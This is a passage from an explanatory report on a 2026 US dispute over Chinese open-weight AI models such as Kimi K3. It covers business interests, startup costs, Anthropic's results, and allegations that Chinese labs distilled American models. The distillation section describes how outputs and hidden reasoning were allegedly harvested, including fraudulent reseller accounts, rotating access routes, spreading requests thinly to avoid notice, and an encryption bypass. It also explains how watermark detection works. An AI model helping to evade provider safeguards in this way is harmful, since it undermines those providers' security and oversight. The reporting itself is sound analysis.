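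Y Combinator took the clearest position of the big startup investors. It signed both letters, and the founders' letter explicitly defends access to Chinese models. Andreessen Horowitz signed the larger companies' letter. The list of signatories published by Microsoft also includes 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Signing that letter doesn't show what these firms, or any other signatory, thought of sanctions on Moonshot.

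### Investors worried about dependence

No prominent venture investor appears to have publicly called for a ban on Chinese models in July 2026. Some had a financial reason to want one. OpenAI and Anthropic had received over 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of the year, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). But an investor with a stake in Anthropic may also have invested in startups that run on Kimi or Qwen. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios in June that he supported clear regulation of American models.

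The worry about dependence came mostly from others, including companies that sell alternatives. In June the venture capital newsletter Newcomer quoted the maker of Laguna XS.2, an open model for coding, as saying that companies could not all build on intelligence from "only three companies in the world" or from "Chinese players". His answer was to publish another model, which could reduce dependence without banning any existing ones. Investors were funding a growing number of startups with similar ideas.

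Startups have good reason to worry about relying on Chinese models, regardless of who raises the concern, because a supplier can cut off access. Fortune (2026) reported on July 8 that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. A startup would keep the copy it had already downloaded, but it might never get the next version. Models fall behind within months, so this is a serious risk for a company whose plan assumes regular free upgrades.

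The House chairmen were more concerned about how hard Chinese models would be to remove. They pointed to the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the two companies' products in 2012, but small carriers kept buying them because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. The chairmen argued that AI models would be harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The comparison is imperfect, since a downloaded model doesn't need its Chinese maker to maintain it, but it explains why someone might want to restrict these models before they become common.

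A third worry is that free Chinese models leave little of the market for American developers of open models. In a letter, Senator Cotton's office described customers moving to Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative, and argued that to set the standards, the United States needs the world to build on American models. For an investor in an American open-model company, this is the best commercial argument for restriction, because a ban would give that company customers at the expense of the startups that had to switch.

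### Would hundreds of companies fail?

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that would close, so Doshi's prediction can only be tested indirectly, starting with the number of companies that depend on Chinese models.

The most quoted estimate, that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, is probably too high. Cotton's letter cites it from a report, and *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* attributes a similar number to "some estimates". *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that in a November 2025 survey of 375 AI builders, only 70% of teams used open models from any country, even in a minor role. Y Combinator's figure of nearly half is more useful because it covers companies that run most of their work on open-weight models, though it also includes those using American and European models.

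Traffic figures suggest heavy use of Chinese models, at least among developers who use OpenRouter, a service for switching easily between models. Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used there rose from 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to 46% by mid-2026, according to Sina. 华侨网 puts it at nearly 60%. Neither figure measures how many companies use Chinese models, since one busy coding tool can use more tokens than a thousand small startups.

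Hundreds of startups plausibly relied on Chinese models in July. Whether they would have gone out of business without them depends on their costs. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that in August open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through a gateway run by Vercel, a cloud company, but accounted for only 14% of the spending. That makes the average closed-model token about eight times as expensive as the average open-weight token. If prices rose that much, a startup that had been spending 5% of its revenue on models would spend 40% for the same number of tokens, which would be painful but perhaps survivable. For a startup that had been spending 20%, the model bill would exceed its revenue. The real increase would often be smaller, because developers tend to use expensive models for harder work and could switch to a cheaper closed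 model.

Startups could also move to an American open-weight model, but none available in July could fully replace the best Chinese models. OpenAI and Google had both released open models, and Laguna XS.2 was available for coding. As late as November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee found that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

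American open-weight options have improved since July. Mozilla noted in September that a major American lab had returned to releasing open weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. That lag could put a startup that sells the best coding assistant out of business, but a startup that sells an invoice-sorting tool would probably manage. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analytics to Chinese models. Routine work like this should be the easiest to move to American models.

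A sudden ban in July would probably have put some startups with thin margins out of business and given others, such as Cursor, months of extra work. The evidence doesn't suggest that hundreds would have failed immediately, and a long transition period would have reduced the damage. A ban would probably affect more companies now than in July. By November, open-weight models handled 30.9% of the enterprise traffic that Databricks measured, more than four times the July share. On November 20, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The founders had asked for much the same thing in July, as the first of their two conditions.

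## What each side stood to gain or lose

Almost every company that took a public position in July stood to gain or lose money from restrictions on Chinese models. Forlini thought that everyone who weighed in on a ban had a business interest in preventing it. That fits Nvidia and the startups well, but Anthropic and OpenAI had an obvious interest in getting a ban. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder. He thought it was mostly about money and market power, with the security argument added on.

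### Closed-model developers preparing to sell shares

Kimi K3 came out at a delicate moment for the two biggest closed labs, which were preparing to ask investors to pay for years of future sales. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI disclosed a similar filing a week later but had not decided when to list, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By mid-July, Moonshot was offering a model nearly as good as theirs for less than a third of the price.

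The labs charge businesses largely by the token. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, argued that this gives Anthropic a reason to steer customers towards expensive models, against their interests (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)).

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. These businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which tend to have engineers who can move work to an open model. The labs could therefore lose a lot of revenue even if very few companies switched.

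According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two labs would win over the White House and secure their market position before going public. But a ban was risky for the labs too, because it might encourage the government to restrict American models again, as the Commerce Department had in June.

### Nvidia and the cloud companies

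Nvidia sells chips regardless of which model runs on them. Data centers accounted for $75.25 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue in one quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026). Huang told Axios, "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers," Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Economists call models and chips complements. People use them together, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. AI customers pay for both the model and the machines that run it. If the model is nearly free, they can spend more on the machines, as Bloomberg pointed out in its report for The Straits Times.

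Nvidia also had a defensive reason to support open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers, but they are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Forlini suggests that open models could become Nvidia's main source of business over time. Nvidia would still suffer if Dean Ball were right that cheap models deter investment in the frontier labs, because those labs and their cloud suppliers place some of the biggest chip orders.

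Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers that customers can use to run open models, and they also resell closed models for a fee. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that customers who bought Claude through these clouds provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If a customer drops Claude and runs Kimi on rented Amazon servers, Amazon loses the resale fee but gains rent. Outsiders can't tell which is worth more, but Amazon is better off when it can sell both. Smaller hosts such as Fireworks and Together depend much more on open models and would have lost more from a ban.

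### Meta, other model makers and the startups

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so cheap models threaten little of its revenue and reduce the cost of the AI it uses. But Meta also makes open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese ones could have helped it. Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American one, accounted for 7%, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). These figures come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), which draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. Menlo invests in Anthropic.

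Google, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee also make open models and could have gained customers who had to give up Kimi or Qwen. All four signed the open-weights letter.

Access to models is sometimes a startup's largest cost. Lindy, a 25-person AI company in San Francisco, was spending more each month on model access than on payroll. In June it changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4. Lindy says its running costs for AI fell by about 95%, and that calls to the model succeeded as often as before but took slightly longer (凤凰网, *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型*, 2026). Coinbase, a much larger cryptocurrency company, made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and cut its AI spending nearly in half while its token use kept growing.

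Some startups also buy models from a competitor. Anthropic, for example, supplies models for Cursor and sells a rival product, Claude Code, so Cursor's maker has a reason to want another supplier even if Anthropic's prices are fair.

### Who owns part of whom

The big technology companies own stakes in the closed labs whose prices the Chinese models were undercutting. This table values Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at its share price when it listed on November 19, 2026.

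| Company | Stake or investment | Business with the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, about $161 billion | Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with it by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, about $147 billion | Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with it by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, valued at $135 billion in October 2025 | Received close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs |
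| Nvidia | $10 billion committed to Anthropic's private share sale in November 2026 | Sells chips to both labs |

All four companies signed the open-weights letter. Amazon and Google already owned large stakes in Anthropic in July. In June, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was probably worth between $135 billion and $160 billion and that Google held about 14%. If cheap Chinese models had cut that valuation by a tenth, each company would have lost roughly $14 billion or more on paper. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all.

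These stakes carry no control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. It also says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as Lichtenberg reports. This makes it less surprising that Anthropic's largest investor signed a letter that Anthropic would not.

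Microsoft disclosed its stake in OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, though later share sales may have diluted it. OpenAI is also a Microsoft customer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had a lot to lose from anything that hurt OpenAI's finances, but it still led the work on the letter.

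Nvidia has financial ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and in November it announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), published four months after the dispute, reports the $10 billion commitment to Anthropic. In the week of Huang's visit to Washington, Nvidia also invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, another American lab.

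### Nvidia's separate interest in China

Nvidia also wants to sell chips to Chinese companies, which Anthropic opposes. Huang said in October 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for its advanced chips from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he said.

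American rules were only partly responsible for Nvidia's lost sales in China. The Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in 2022, and the company designed a weaker chip that complied. The Trump administration blocked some sales in April 2025, then granted licences in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had reportedly told domestic companies not to buy the compliant chips. In October 2025 Nvidia was forecasting no sales in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said any would be "a bonus".

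He argued that the United States was giving up one of the world's largest computer markets and that China's AI researchers should be building on American technology. Amodei argued in his July post that the chips would let Chinese labs build more powerful models. Each man's argument suits his company: Nvidia would sell more chips, and Anthropic would face weaker competitors.

The Entity List connects the dispute over Chinese models to the one over chip sales. If Commerce had added Moonshot to the list, Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell it anything, so Huang had a reason to oppose a listing even if no American firm ever used Kimi K3. But the two restrictions don't have to go together. Amodei wanted to let American businesses use Chinese models while denying chips to the companies that make them.

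### A billion tokens at July's prices

The startups had a financial interest in keeping access to Chinese models. In July the list price for a million output tokens, the ones a model generates, was $50 for Claude Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A startup that generated a billion output tokens a month would pay $50,000 a month with Fable 5 and $15,000 with Kimi K3, so switching to Kimi K3 would save it $420,000 a year if nothing else changed.

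Much else would change, starting with input tokens, the text that a model reads. Developers charge for these separately, and usually much less, and a coding tool may read many pages for every line it writes. Menlo's average prices across all kinds of tokens are far lower than those in the example, at about $0.70 per million for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. Cheap input tokens probably explain part of the difference, and so does the choice of model, because few customers use the most expensive one for everything. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. On Menlo's averages, closed models cost about five times as much as open ones, whereas in the example Fable 5 costs 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4.

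The number of tokens used per task also affects cost, because some models write much more than others to reach the same answer. Kimi K3 would lose its price advantage over Fable 5 if it needed 3.3 times as many output tokens. DeepSeek V4 would lose its advantage if it needed 57 times as many.

List prices include the use of the developer's servers, but a company that runs its own copy of a model has to pay for hosting. A suitable rack of Nvidia hardware costs $4 million. The company would have to generate 80 billion output tokens before its savings on Fable 5's output price covered the rack alone. At a billion tokens a month, that would take almost seven years, so most startups rent.

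Quality is the hardest thing to put a price on. Suppose a task takes 100,000 output tokens, which cost $5 with Fable 5 and $1.50 with Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 failed on five more tasks in every hundred than Fable 5, and each failure took $70 of an engineer's time to repair, the repairs would add $3.50 to the average task and cancel the saving. A company that sorts invoices may never notice such failures, but one that writes banking software probably would.

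Lindy's and Coinbase's experiences suggest that switching can still save money. But both companies chose to switch and were happy to talk about it, so they probably did better than average.

### How many American firms use Chinese models

Ball's warning holds only if cheap models take business from the closed labs or force them to cut prices, and investors then give the labs less money. Huang expected cheap models to enlarge the market instead. Both arguments start with customers using cheap models, so adoption figures are relevant to that first step.

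Companies were already moving some work to Chinese models before Kimi K3. Models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios pointed out that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model.

Ramp's payment records, which cover a much broader group of American businesses, gave less cause for alarm. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used a platform offering many models, up from 4.5% in January. Of those platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. The median platform user spent $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the median business that spent money on AI.

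Ramp concluded that Chinese and open models did not appear to be replacing the American labs. This fits Huang's view that companies use both, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that moves 95% of its work from Claude to DeepSeek still counts as an Anthropic customer if it makes one payment a month. Ramp also measures the use of open models only by proxy. It overcounts because the platforms it tracks also offer closed models, but it misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

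Adoption has grown since then, but the amount depends on the measure. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a later analysis by Kharazian, put platform use at 6.4% of AI-spending businesses. Blake reports a much steeper, fourfold rise in open models' share of Databricks traffic. Menlo's survey found that open models' share of the tokens used by American companies rose from 11% in September 2025 to 19% a year later, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. These results can all be right, because a few firms can use an enormous number of cheap tokens.

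Spending is the better measure for testing Ball's argument because it funds frontier research. If Chinese models had 89% of the open-model share, they received less than 4% of what American companies spent on models in September. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic handled about 12% of tokens on OpenRouter but received roughly half of the spending.

By a rough estimate from Menlo's figures, a ban would have raised the closed developers' revenue from American companies by about a fifth. This assumes that Chinese models handled 17% of all tokens (89% of the open models' 19%), that closed models handled 81%, and that all the Chinese models' tokens would have moved to closed models at the average closed price. The real gain from switching would have been smaller, because companies would have used fewer tokens at five times the price and some would have chosen an American open model.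 But the estimate leaves out the benefit the labs may care about most, which is that without Chinese competition they might not have to cut prices for existing customers.

### Anthropic's revenue after Kimi K3

Anthropic, one of the two labs, listed its shares in November, so its filings show how it did in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

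| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.72 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Increase on previous quarter | – | 6.84 | 5.40 |
| Growth | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | – | 0.97 | –0.57 |

Huang's supporters can point out that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Ball's supporters can reply that growth slowed sharply just after Kimi K3 appeared, and that Anthropic added $1.44 billion less revenue than it had added the quarter before.

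Lower prices explain some of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which is a little over 40% of that $1.44 billion. Nolan thought competitors' price cuts might have caused this, but those competitors included OpenAI and Google as well as the Chinese labs.

*Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, a Chinese financial report by 赵, blames the growing share of open models for pushing down token prices generally. Kharazian, whose payment data the article relies on, instead attributes the slowdown mainly to falling prices for the top models. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, he wrote that Chinese and open models did not seem to be driving the trends he saw. Some companies had told him they were making cheaper models the default for all staff, but that can mean using a smaller closed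 model. Kharazian is more convincing on the companies he can observe, though cheap Chinese models could still put pressure on prices without many firms switching, because customers only need to be able to threaten to leave.

There were other possible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's models had for a time compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentioned problems with how Fable retains customers' data and claims of a seasonal lull. SaaStr was sceptical about the lull, calculating that an August holiday dip would have to be about two and a half times as large as the Christmas one to explain the whole gap.

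The operating loss is even weaker evidence for Ball's argument. Anthropic attributed it mainly to expensive computing power bought under short-term contracts, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. A company that rents extra machines at high prices usually does so because customer demand exceeds its capacity.

### Why revenue cannot settle the argument

Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned if Moonshot had never released Kimi K3. Spending on AI was rising so quickly that a lab could lose a lot of business to Chinese models and still grow. By Menlo's estimate, annualised spending on deploying AI in companies worldwide rose from $33 billion in 2025 to $176.8 billion in September 2026, and the share going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. This is roughly what Huang predicted, but cheap models may have contributed little to the growth. Menlo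 attributes much of it to AI agents, which keep using tokens long after a person has stopped typing.

Revenue also reflects both price and volume. In October the average price of a token fell 21% in a month, according to Kharazian, while businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the two labs' prices fell by that much, businesses' use of their tokens must have risen by more than a quarter. Such growth is excellent for Nvidia but does very little for the labs. Huang and Ball could therefore both be right, because the market can grow while less of the money reaches the companies that train frontier models.

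The two labs' revenues are also hard to compare. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, then records the partners' share as a cost. OpenAI counts only what it receives, according to Goldman Sachs, as reported by 赵. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, well below the nearly $70 billion the market had expected, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*. That shortfall is at least as relevant to Ball's argument as anything in Anthropic's accounts, but it doesn't show who took the sales.

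Ball's main claim was about investment, so the labs' fundraising tests it more directly than their sales do. The evidence is mixed. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The article attributes the cuts to falling technology shares, higher financing costs and doubts about when spending on computers will pay off. Investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, but it listed at $1.5 trillion.

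Competition from cheap models did not appear to have left Anthropic short of money. Its share sale was due to raise $81.3 billion, and it had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to Mowshowitz. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

This doesn't refute Ball's argument, which was about what would happen if open-weight models came to dominate. They accounted for only 4% of American companies' spending on models. His argument will be tested if that share grows large, or if the labs have to match Chinese prices to prevent that. For now, the evidence contradicts only the stronger fear, common in July, that Kimi K3 would quickly undermine the frontier labs' finances.

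### Do interests explain the positions?

Companies' interests predict fairly well which broad side they took. Nvidia wanted more people to use AI, startups wanted cheap models, and the labs with the most to lose from Chinese competition complained about it most. Those interests explain the details much less well. Anthropic and OpenAI had very similar interests, since both sold mostly closed models and were preparing to go public, but OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic refused.

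Amodei was the clearest example of someone speaking against his company's interest. He opposed a ban that he conceded would have protected American AI companies. The concession may have done him little harm, since he was under pressure to answer critics and still wanted chip controls and safety tests that might hold back his rivals. But a company that only wanted protection could have stayed silent while others argued for the ban, and Amodei instead gave the ban's opponents a good argument.

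The interests of the American open-model developers are less obvious. Meta, Google and the smaller labs could have asked Washington to remove the Chinese models that were taking most of their market, but there is no sign that they did so in public. The letter didn't commit them to defending Kimi K3, however, and Google and Meta may have worried that rules written for Chinese open models would later apply to their own.

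Signing went against the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as shareholders, but probably served their interests as cloud companies. Almost any position would have suited one interest or the other, so these interests explain very little about why the companies signed.

People's beliefs can also influence where they work. Anthropic's founders were worried about dangerous AI before they had a product to protect, and people who share that worry are more likely to work there. Their beliefs now match the company's interests, but their jobs may not have caused those beliefs.

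People with a financial interest in the dispute can still be right. Huang profits if cheap models increase the use of AI, and they may well do so. Ball's employer would benefit from weaker competition, but it is still fair to ask whether investors will pay for models that others can undercut. Anyone can check these arguments against prices, revenue and investment. Self-interest is a greater concern when a company relies on evidence that only it can see, such as Anthropic's records of which accounts were copying Claude.

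## Whether Chinese labs copied American models

Bessent threatened sanctions on the grounds that Chinese developers had stolen from American labs. There is good evidence that several collected answers from American models in bulk, through accounts they were not supposed to have. It is much less clear that this was illegal, and nobody has shown how much of Kimi K3's ability came from it. Officials who said "theft" in July usually did not distinguish between the collection, its legality and its contribution to K3.

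### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, say 90% for one word and 8% for another, and then picking one. Textbook distillation trains a weaker model to match all of a stronger model's probabilities, which carry more information about the stronger model than the chosen words do. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) explains the accusation against Moonshot as textbook distillation. But Claude's customers receive only text, not the probabilities, so a Chinese lab would have to use a cruder method.

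The lab starts by writing a huge number of requests about the skills it wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

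The lab saves Claude's answers and throws away the bad ones. This is easy for code, because the lab can run each program and keep only those that work. The lab then shows its own model the same requests and adjusts the model's weights, token by token, to make the saved answers more likely. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a student attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This requires many tasks and a way to grade the attempts. According to Anthropic, labs used Claude to generate tasks, and DeepSeek had it grade answers against a rubric. A student trained on Claude's grades may never be given Claude's writing to imitate, so it could benefit without sounding like Claude.

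The teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable. The best models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and their developers usually hide it or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. The result may not match Claude's actual reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it.

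All this can teach a model how to divide up a coding job, when to use a tool and what a good answer looks like. It can't pass on the teacher's weights, its design, or knowledge that never appears in its answers. The student also needs considerable ability already, because a much weaker model trained on Fable's answers would mostly learn to imitate their style. That ability comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text, and Moonshot had to do that itself.

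Moonshot's published training method also included distillation. Unofficial research notes on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 describe how the company trained nine specialist versions with reinforcement learning, then used several teachers to train the final model. The teachers appear to have been Moonshot's own specialists, so the word "distillation" in a technical report is not evidence of copying from Claude.

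### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI made its accusation first, against DeepSeek, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and had since detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences.

The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the most specific parts of the memo. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. It also said it knew that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. The quoted passages describe these methods but don't give the number of accounts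 or requests, so they provide little evidence of the scale of the copying.

Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June it also named Alibaba. The table combines the two disclosures. Its information on Alibaba's targets comes from the summary in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by SCSP, a Washington think tank.

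| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, "censorship-safe" answers on political topics |

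DeepSeek, the company most associated with distillation in the press, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February disclosure.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs reached it through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Anthropic said it had linked each of the February campaigns to a lab with "high confidence", using internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected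 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The evidence is fairly detailed, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available", but it released totals and one approximate prompt, not the account records. It had good reason to withhold the records, since they would show the accused labs how to hide better. SCSP, which supports the accusations, labels all the figures "provider-reported allegations".

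The totals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic said that the resellers mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and didn't explain how it separated the two. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges came through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 26 per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could easily produce that many. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with so much traffic "the goal was clearly replication". The repetition that Anthropic described in its February post is better evidence of copying than the volume, because ordinary customers don't send thousands of versions of the same request.

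Moonshot's engineers may also have used Claude just to help write code. That could explain why the accounts matched senior staff, but it is unlikely to explain 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies. All these accusers compete with the companies they accuse. But several firms with separate records have reported much the same behaviour, and they are unlikely to have all invented it. Chinese labs very probably collected the outputs of American models on a large scale.

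### The accusation about Kimi K3

Kratsios's July 22 claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 was narrower, and he gave less support for it. Anthropic's February disclosure covered earlier Claude models. Kratsios said Moonshot could avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of reaching American models, but he published none of the information behind his claims. The next day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence.

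Some researchers doubted that Moonshot had had time to copy Fable. SiliconANGLE reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said Fable had "only been publicly available since July 1st". Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, and Hancock thought two weeks was far too short to collect that much data, train a model on it and release it.

Hancock's date seems too late. Axios wrote that Fable 5 arrived in June, and Nusca (2026), in *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing industrial distillation problem*, also says Anthropic released it that month. Hancock may have been counting from Fable's return, because Commerce's export controls had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline in June. Moonshot could therefore have had some access to Fable several weeks before the launch.

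Even so, Fable can't have been the source of most of what K3 learned, because nobody pre-trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in a few weeks. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers during fine-tuning, near the end of training.

A later report alleged something like this. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the report said Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 and used data from OpenAI's older GPT-4o for Kimi K2, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Chinese lab. "Significant" doesn't specify an amount, though, and Moonshot could have used a lot of Fable's answers without gaining much from them.

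In July, OpenAI was more careful than the White House. Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models, and he called K3 "pretty good", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

On the evening of September 30, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Someone had bypassed the encryption that protects the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

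Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. That is far fewer than the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic counted, but a page of a model's real reasoning is probably worth more to a rival than a page of its answers. The average of four requests per account suggests that someone was trying to avoid notice. OpenAI began disrupting the campaign in July, the month Moonshot launched K3, so it doesn't follow that any of this reasoning went into K3. Brockman's uncertainty in July was reasonable, and it is still reasonable to be uncertain about K3 itself.

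### Bessent's "watermarks"

Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but he didn't name any models. Treasury doesn't appear to have published an example or explained what he meant by "watermarks," which is also a technical term.

A developer can watermark its model's text by making the model slightly prefer certain words. A secret key picks a new set of preferred words at each point in the text. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the preferred words. If the key marks half of all words as preferred, they will make up about 50% of ordinary text but might make up 60% of watermarked text. Over 1,000 words, ordinary text has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 60%.

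A student trained on enough watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the same preference. If it used preferred words 52% of the time, a 1,000-word sample would be too small to show this, because chance often produces a difference that small. In a 10,000-word sample, the probability of chance producing it would be about 3 in 100,000, so the result would be strong evidence that the student had learned from the teacher's text.

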